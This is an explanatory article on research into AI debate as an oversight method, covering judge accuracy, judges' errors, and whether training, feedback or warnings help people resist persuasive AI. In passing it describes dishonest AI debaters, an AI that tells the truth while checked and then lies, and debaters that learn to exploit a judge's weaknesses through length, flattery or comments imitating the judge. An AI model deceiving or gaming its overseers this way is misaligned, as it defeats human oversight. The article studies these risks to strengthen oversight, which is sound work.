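When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges answering correctly 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 lied poorly, and judges answered correctly in 87% of its dishonest consultancies. It also debated poorly and kept repeating quotations. Models have become far better at arguing since 2023, so the results with human debaters are probably the better guide to today's systems.

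Even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%, because some of the questions were faulty. Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct, and estimated from their replies that the best possible score was about 92.5%. That would leave judges room to improve by 8.5 points. The researchers acknowledge that the true limit may be higher, because people can sometimes guess which answer the question's author intended. They attributed only three of the wrong verdicts, or 2% of all the debates, to a bad question.

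### Some judges are better than others

The two best judges got all 36 of their debates right, and everyone in the top half of the group scored at least 90%. Some of that is luck, since the average judge saw only about eight debates. Michael and colleagues used a statistical model to separate luck from skill. They estimated that a judge one standard deviation above average would get about 90% of debates right, compared with about 79% for a judge one standard deviation below. The estimate is rough because there were so few judges. Still, the result differs sharply from lie detection, where differences between judges explain almost none of the variation in accuracy. If some people really are better at judging debates, others might be able to learn what they do.

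Researchers can also pick the better judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar story experiment with AI debaters and paid judges. They trained 30 people and kept 21, choosing those who tended to agree with other people's verdicts and explained their own well. These judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two possible answers.

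These judges had no feedback after their initial training, so people can evidently judge debates well without being told the right answer each time. It isn't clear how much the training contributed, because there was no untrained group to compare them with, and the researchers had also dropped nine people and screened the questions more strictly for ambiguity.

The four experiments have something odd in common:

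| Experiment | Debate | Consultancy | What judges could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 58% | 49% | Only the arguments |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 60% | Cited sources |
| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | 84% | 74% | Verified quotations |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% | Verified quotations |

Debate raises accuracy by nine or ten points in every row, but accuracy with debate ranges from 58% to 88%. The judges, subjects and debaters all differed, but the last column probably explains a good part of the range. In the debate about supersonic flights, one AI said Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic airliner. A reader who can't look anything up has to decide which AI to believe, which is closer to lie detection than to evaluating an argument. Of the judges who replied to Khan and colleagues'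 survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

### Why judges were wrong

Michael and colleagues went back over the debates between people that had ended in a wrong verdict, about 24 of them, and labelled what had gone wrong. They didn't sort the mistakes by remedy, but most of them fall fairly naturally into groups:

| Possible remedy | Mistake | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
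| A rule | Judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| A rule | Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% |
| Training | Judge missed a clear argument | 38% |
| Training | Judge followed a false hunch | 29% |
| Training | Judge misread the question | 17% |
| Training | Judge relied on the honest debater's manner | 13% |
| Training | Judge fell for rhetoric or style | 8% |
| Better debaters | Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% |
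| Better debaters | Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% |
| Better debaters | Honest debater said something false | 8% |
| Better debaters | Debate was hard to follow | 4% |
| Better questions | Question or official answer was faulty | 13% |
| Better questions | Question turned on a fine shade of meaning | 8% |
| Better questions | Story only implied the answer | 4% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because the average wrong verdict had more than two labels. For example, a judge might have missed an argument in a debate where the honest side had also left out its best evidence, and correcting either mistake alone might not have changed the verdict.

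### Stopping too early

A third of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after a single round or as soon as they had changed their minds. In both cases the debaters had no chance to respond to what had persuaded the judge. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in these situations, which would take no training.

Judges were wrong 16% of the time, and a third of that is about five percentage points. Correcting all of those verdicts would have raised accuracy from 84% to about 89%, which is the most the rule could have achieved. If half of them had stayed wrong after another round, accuracy would have been about 87%, and the extra round might also have led some judges to abandon a correct answer.

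Judges had good reason to continue even without a rule. For someone who is 90% sure, another round is worth the charge if it raises their confidence by just two percentage points. Judges also learned the right answer after every debate, so they could see how stopping early had hurt them. Feedback and incentives together still didn't eliminate this mistake, perhaps because judging another round is tiring.

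In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, every debate ran for three rounds and nobody could stop early. Judges were 88% accurate, close to what the rule might have achieved in the earlier study, but the two studies differed in too many other ways for this comparison to be a proper test of the rule.

### Missed arguments and false hunches

Training would have to deal mainly with missed arguments and false hunches. Missed arguments affected 38% of the wrong verdicts, or about six in every 100 debates. Training might fix other mistakes too, but a wrong verdict can have more than one label, so the total could be anywhere from six to nearly all of the 16 wrong verdicts per 100 debates. Training would correct that many only if the judge would have been right without the mistake.

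The judge in the debate about Pashkov missed an argument by overlooking a few words on the screen. A course in logic probably wouldn't prevent this, because the mistake was in reading rather than in understanding how arguments work. A habit of writing down each side's best evidence before giving a probability might. False hunches are closer to what critical-thinking courses deal with, because the judge has to notice that a belief came from outside the debate.

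Khan and colleagues labelled their judges' mistakes in a similar way. Missed arguments contributed to wrong verdicts in about three of every 100 debates, half the rate in the earlier study. False hunches contributed to wrong verdicts in fewer than one in 100, compared with about five. Training could explain these drops, but the selection of judges or the choice of questions could explain them just as well. Missed arguments still contributed to a quarter of the wrong verdicts, even though the judges had been picked for being careful.

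The debaters were mostly to blame for the wrong verdicts in that study. In 67% of them, the honest AI had chosen its quotations badly, often when the story contained a passage that would have settled the question. Training can't help a judge weigh evidence that neither debater presents. These mistakes should become rarer as AI systems improve, although dishonest debaters will improve too. Debaters that learn from a judge's verdicts can also adapt to that judge's weaknesses, as Kenton and colleagues saw with AI judges.

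Some arguments may be too hard for any judge to evaluate, even with training. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates about physics problems, run by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in which the dishonest side could build a long argument out of many small steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step had failed. A judge can't be expected to find a flaw that the honest expert can't, so training could at most teach the judge to remain unsure. This wasn't a significant problem in the debates about stories, where a short quotation could often settle a dispute.

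### Knowing when to be unsure

Judges in the 2023 study were overconfident when they were nearly certain. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. The scoring formula penalizes this heavily. A judge who says 99% and is right 88% of the time will average −0.81 before the deduction for extra rounds, while one who says 88% will average −0.53. The difference is enough to offset the deduction for five more rounds of debate.

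Michael and colleagues recommend calibration training, in which people learn to match their confidence to how often they are right. This training is promising because judges need only a record of their past verdicts, not an explanation of each mistake. But a rule could again achieve much of the same improvement. Khan and colleagues capped judges' confidence at 95%. With that cap, the overconfident judge in the example would average −0.58, which removes about four-fifths of the loss. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study were, if anything, slightly too cautious about debates. They were at least 75% sure in about two-thirds of the debates they read as finished transcripts, and in those they were right 94% of the time.

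### What the feedback added

Michael and colleagues gave every judge feedback because they wanted to see how well debate works when judges are as good as possible, so they had no group without feedback for comparison. The study therefore can't show whether the judges would have reached the same 84% accuracy without feedback, or with half as much practice. A rise in accuracy over the months wouldn't have shown that feedback improved the judges, because the debaters were getting feedback too, and a better honest debater makes the judge's job easier.

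Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, when many of the judges already had months of practice. If practice with feedback helped, it should have helped judges more in the consultancies, so the ten-point advantage of debate may be an underestimate. The advantage remained, though only just, when the researchers allowed for differences between the judges who took part in each.

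The group also met regularly to discuss cases that had gone wrong, and these meetings produced two kinds of advice. The first was about getting better evidence. Judges facing a lone consultant were advised to argue for the other answer and see whether the consultant could disprove it, or to ask for the passages just before and after a quotation. This ought to work on almost anyone. The second was about catching GPT-4, which sometimes gave away the correct answer if the judge asked it to summarise the whole story. Like the signs that students learned from videos of exam cheats, this cue could be useless against a different liar, such as the next model.

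### What a proper trial would take

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that randomly assigned some debate judges to training or feedback and others to none, then tested both groups on new debates. One reason may be its size. Suppose that training could achieve the same improvement as the best case for the stopping rule, from 84% to 89%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual significance test, researchers would need

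*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.89 × 0.11) ÷ (0.89 − 0.84)² ≈ 730

judgements in each group. The two groups together would need more than nine times as many debates as Michael and colleagues collected between people, and their project took nearly a year.

The 730 judgements also have to be independent, and several verdicts from one person aren't. If each judge made ten judgements and judges differed in skill as much as the 2023 model suggests, the number would rise to about 900 per group, or 90 trained and 90 untrained judges. Detecting a gain of ten points would take only about 150 independent judgements per group, but nothing in the error table suggests that a short course would achieve that gain. A gain of five points could still be important if debate works only when judges are above some threshold of ability.

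Researchers could save most of the cost of a trial by reusing debates. In Khan and colleagues' study, the same judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters during the debate or only read a finished transcript, so a trial wouldn't need live debaters. Everyone could read the same transcripts, which would also remove differences in difficulty between the two groups. Khan and colleagues' 21 judges produced 953 judgements in about four weeks, so 1,800 judgements is within reach of an ordinary research budget. To find out whether training stops people from deciding too early, the researchers could reveal the transcript one round at a time and let the judge choose when to finish.

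Training should also be compared with asking more people to judge each debate. Carro and colleagues sorted their judges into groups of three after the fact and took the majority's answer, which was right 62.5% of the time. That is almost exactly what would be expected from judges who are each right 58.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again did not raise accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after). Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts on each question, giving more weight to the confident ones, and raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. That gain is larger than the stopping rule could have produced and required no training, but it means paying up to six judges instead of one.

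## Whether feedback and warnings protect people against persuasive AI

Researchers don't seem to have tested feedback on debate judges in a randomised trial, but they have tested it on people who take advice from an AI system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people discussed questions with an adviser and then decided whether to accept its answer. Feedback taught people which advisers to distrust, but it's much less clear that it taught them to recognise a bad argument, which a debate judge needs to do.

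### Learning which adviser to distrust

People first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth no bigger than one would be smoother. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time for some people, half the time for others and never for the rest. On the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer.

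In the first experiment, 123 students were told the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth and last question, 95% of those whose adviser had always been right adopted its answer, compared with 80% of those whose adviser had been right half the time and 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong on all four earlier questions. So people did learn from feedback, but most still followed an adviser that had always been wrong.

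The last question was the one each student felt least sure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. The adviser with the very poor record therefore persuaded about 20 percentage points more students than chance would explain. The students knew this adviser was unreliable, rating its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. False claims persuaded them about as often as true ones (82% versus 76%, a gap that could be due to chance).

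In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback. On the last question, the three kinds of adviser persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them, so the adviser's record made no difference.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was a better test because the researchers assigned feedback at random. It was also harder for the adviser, because the last question was one the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many students gave up the right answer.

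| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had never been right |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed the helpful adviser far more often than the unhelpful one. Without it, they followed the unhelpful adviser slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

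Everyone in the table started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, so anyone who changed their mind made a mistake. Averaged across the two kinds of adviser, about 44% of the students who had conversations made this mistake with feedback and about 43% without it. Feedback made the adviser with a bad record 27 points less persuasive, but it made the one with a good record 29 points more persuasive. An AI system that told the truth while somebody was checking and then started to lie would benefit from the added trust in advisers with good records.

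A good record made an adviser's hints more persuasive too, although the hints contained no argument to evaluate. This suggests that the students had learned to treat the adviser itself as a cue, in the lens model's sense, and that feedback had shown them how well it predicted the truth. Knowing this is useful to someone who asks the same AI assistant for advice every day.

A debate judge can't use that cue, because the two debaters are often copies of the same model and either copy may be assigned to defend the wrong answer. The judge can't work out who is honest in this debate from who was honest in earlier ones. Feedback can help only if the judge learns something about the arguments from it.

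### When people resist false claims

People in these experiments had some ability to evaluate arguments. Among students in the third experiment who had conversations without feedback, the adviser changed minds on the first four questions 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%, so something in the discussion must have helped people tell true answers from false ones.

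But resisting a false claim didn't make participants distrust the adviser who had made it. On the last question, they were about as likely to follow an adviser who had always been wrong as one who had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt confident enough to keep their own answers, but wouldn't hold an error against the adviser until someone else confirmed it.

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either the AI model GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. People ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time, counting cases where they already agreed. A good track record made the AI more persuasive but did not help the human advisers. The last question was now one that people felt sure about, and true claims had an advantage on it. Human advisers persuaded 65% of people when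 arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Jones and colleagues then combined the experiments and found that the advantage of true claims over false ones depended on how confident people had been in their original answers. At 50% confidence, an AI adviser was only about one percentage point more likely to persuade them of a true claim than a false one. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points. This is discouraging for debate, because judges will usually be unsure about the questions that need debating. Confidence was also unreliable, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

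People who enjoy thinking hard were more difficult to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire measuring that enjoyment. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no more difficult to persuade than others. The questionnaire might be useful for choosing judges, but someone who resists persuasion may also resist correct arguments.

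The first three experiments used psychology students at one university, nobody earned more for being right, and each person had only five short conversations. People with more at stake might be more attentive, and people who use an assistant for months might learn more about its weaknesses. None of the experiments tested a debate, in which an opponent can point out what is wrong with a false claim.

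### Short warnings

A warning takes only a few sentences, while feedback requires a series of questions with known answers. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who discussed housing policy or another political subject with an AI model that tried to change their minds. Some participants first read that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, or roughly 2 to 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.

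In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference. Debate judges already know that each debater is trying to win, so they might not learn much from a similar warning.

The warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. But the political questions had no right answers, so Orchinik and Rand couldn't test whether people had become better at rejecting bad arguments or just harder to persuade. They say others should test the warning on factual beliefs and on persuasion that benefits people.

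A debate helps only if the honest debater can change the judge's mind. Suppose half of the judges start with the right answer. The honest debater persuades 60% of those who start out wrong, and the dishonest one persuades 40% of those who start out right. After the debate, 60% of the judges have the right answer. If a warning made both debaters half as persuasive, only 55% would. The warning would stop the dishonest debater from misleading 10% of all the judges, but it would also stop the honest debater from correcting 15%.

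*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to worry about this. Some participants played the part of an AI model in training by predicting words, imitating example answers and choosing the responses that would earn the highest reward, while a control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then dealt with a chatbot that either asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money for no stated cause or recommended a hotel.

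The game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the control group had given in, about 37% of the players would have. The result was only just statistically significant. Players gave in less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Those who did donate gave more than donors in the control group, while those who paid the chatbot with no cause gave less. Players may have become more discerning, but this comparison includes only people who chose to pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

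### Do warnings make people doubt the truth?

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, assigned 749 Americans to one of five groups. One group read about 13 kinds of persuasion, such as appeals to fear or authority, and practised recognising them with feedback. This group also read a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. Everyone then rated how much they believed seven true claims and 13 false ones, which an AI model had written.

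Belief in the true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at about 5.1 out of 7, so the lesson didn't make people doubt everything. But the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims was only 0.23 points larger than in a group that had no lesson, a difference that could be due to chance. For claims on unfamiliar subjects, the gap was 0.42 points larger, which is probably a real gain, though the estimate is imprecise. People rated their familiarity with each subject after the lesson, which might have affected those ratings.

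Another measure, the chance that someone rated a random true claim above a random false one, rose from 76% to 80%. That is encouraging for a short lesson, but 15% of people who started one of the two lessons about persuasion dropped out, compared with 8% in the other groups, so those who finished may have been more motivated.

The reminder about persuasive claims may be an important part of such lessons. When Guo and colleagues gave the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash the same lesson without the reminder, it rated true claims as less believable, but people showed no such effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, describes five studies, involving 7,286 people, that taught participants to recognise emotional manipulation. Participants got better at recognising it, but they got better at judging what was true only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy.

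Warnings don't always protect people against persuasive AI. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI model made biased suggestions for finishing their sentences. People's views moved towards the suggestions. Scientific American reports that they tended not to notice the bias or the change in their views. The researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but Naaman, one of the researchers, said "nothing helped".

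Warnings may work better in a conversation because people can see that someone is arguing with them. Open argument also persuades people more than covert argument does. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For some, it spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This changed their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation changed other people's views by 0.36. Debate judges face open argument, but they also hear from the other side.

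### Bonuses and opposing arguments

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people would judge AI systems better if they had more reason to try, or if they saw the case for both answers. Each of the 192 participants answered four difficult questions, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question the AI model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

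People got 55% right on their own and 71% after questioning the model. They would have got 75% by simply accepting its original answers.

Half of the people knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but this made no significant difference. It was a weak test of incentives because the bonus didn't depend on a person's own accuracy. A person would earn it only if the same model, by imitating their way of questioning, became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on similar questions, and nobody earned it.

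In a second study, with 106 freelancers, the later recruits could earn $15 for each correct answer, or about $500 for a typical participant. They were right about 74% or 75% of the time, compared with 72% to 74% for the earlier recruits, who had no bonus. The researchers had also changed the instructions, so this small difference may not be due to the money. GPT-4 had given the participants answers, 75% of which were right. So people who could earn substantial bonuses and spend about 20 minutes researching each question online did no better than they would have by accepting its answers.

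Half of the people in the first study had also read an argument for each answer before questioning the model. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and the researchers found no clear overall benefit. But when the model's original answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but the result fits the purpose of debate, which is to help a judge notice when an AI system is wrong.

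People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, people had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its responses, or both. Judges could practise these techniques, at least for models that make such mistakes.

### Questions without known answers

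Training debate judges with feedback requires questions with known answers. But as Kenton and colleagues point out, developers who had those answers could use them to train an AI system directly, without a judge. Debate is most useful for tasks such as summarising long documents, doing open-ended research and weighing conflicting values, where there may be no answer key. So judges have to practise on questions with known answers and then work on questions that may not have an answer key.

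People don't get much feedback outside the laboratory either. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial or career advice may come too late for people to learn much from them, and that a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice behind it. Some historical and political disputes never get a clear answer, so a judge who believed the wrong debater may never find out.

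Developers could use mathematics problems or old stories for practice, but those may teach the wrong habits. Judges in the science-fiction debates could often settle a dispute with a short quotation. People who learn to look for a decisive quotation may struggle to judge a debate about values, where there isn't one. Kenton and colleagues, who used mathematics problems, warn that sound arguments may be much harder to tell from merely plausible ones when a question has no objective answer.

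### Debaters that learn the judge's weak points

The other obstacle is that AI debaters can adapt to the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained an AI model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. The judge was a weaker AI model that didn't change during the training. Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments made to look like the judge's. With a critic, it stopped doing this, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

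But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what debaters can do.

A human judge would presumably notice a comment falsely presented as their own, so people won't necessarily fall for the same tricks as this model. But they have other weaknesses, possibly including flattery. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers that flattered people in their first message were more likely to persuade them. Flattery may not have been the cause, but if it does work, debaters trained on human verdicts will probably learn to use it.

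A course can warn judges about flattery, but debaters can keep learning after it ends. Signs that give away a dishonest AI can also disappear when a new model comes out. On the questions that Jones and colleagues used throughout their study, GPT-4.5 admitted it was wrong in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. Recchia and colleagues likewise warn that looking for contradictions won't expose a model that can stay consistent. Judges would need new training as debaters changed, and trainers would have to discover each new trick before they could teach judges to spot it.

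One experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that better judges would help. They rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. In a separate test, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. If human judges have the same problem, they need to learn when to change their minds, and a warning that makes them harder to persuade could make this worse.
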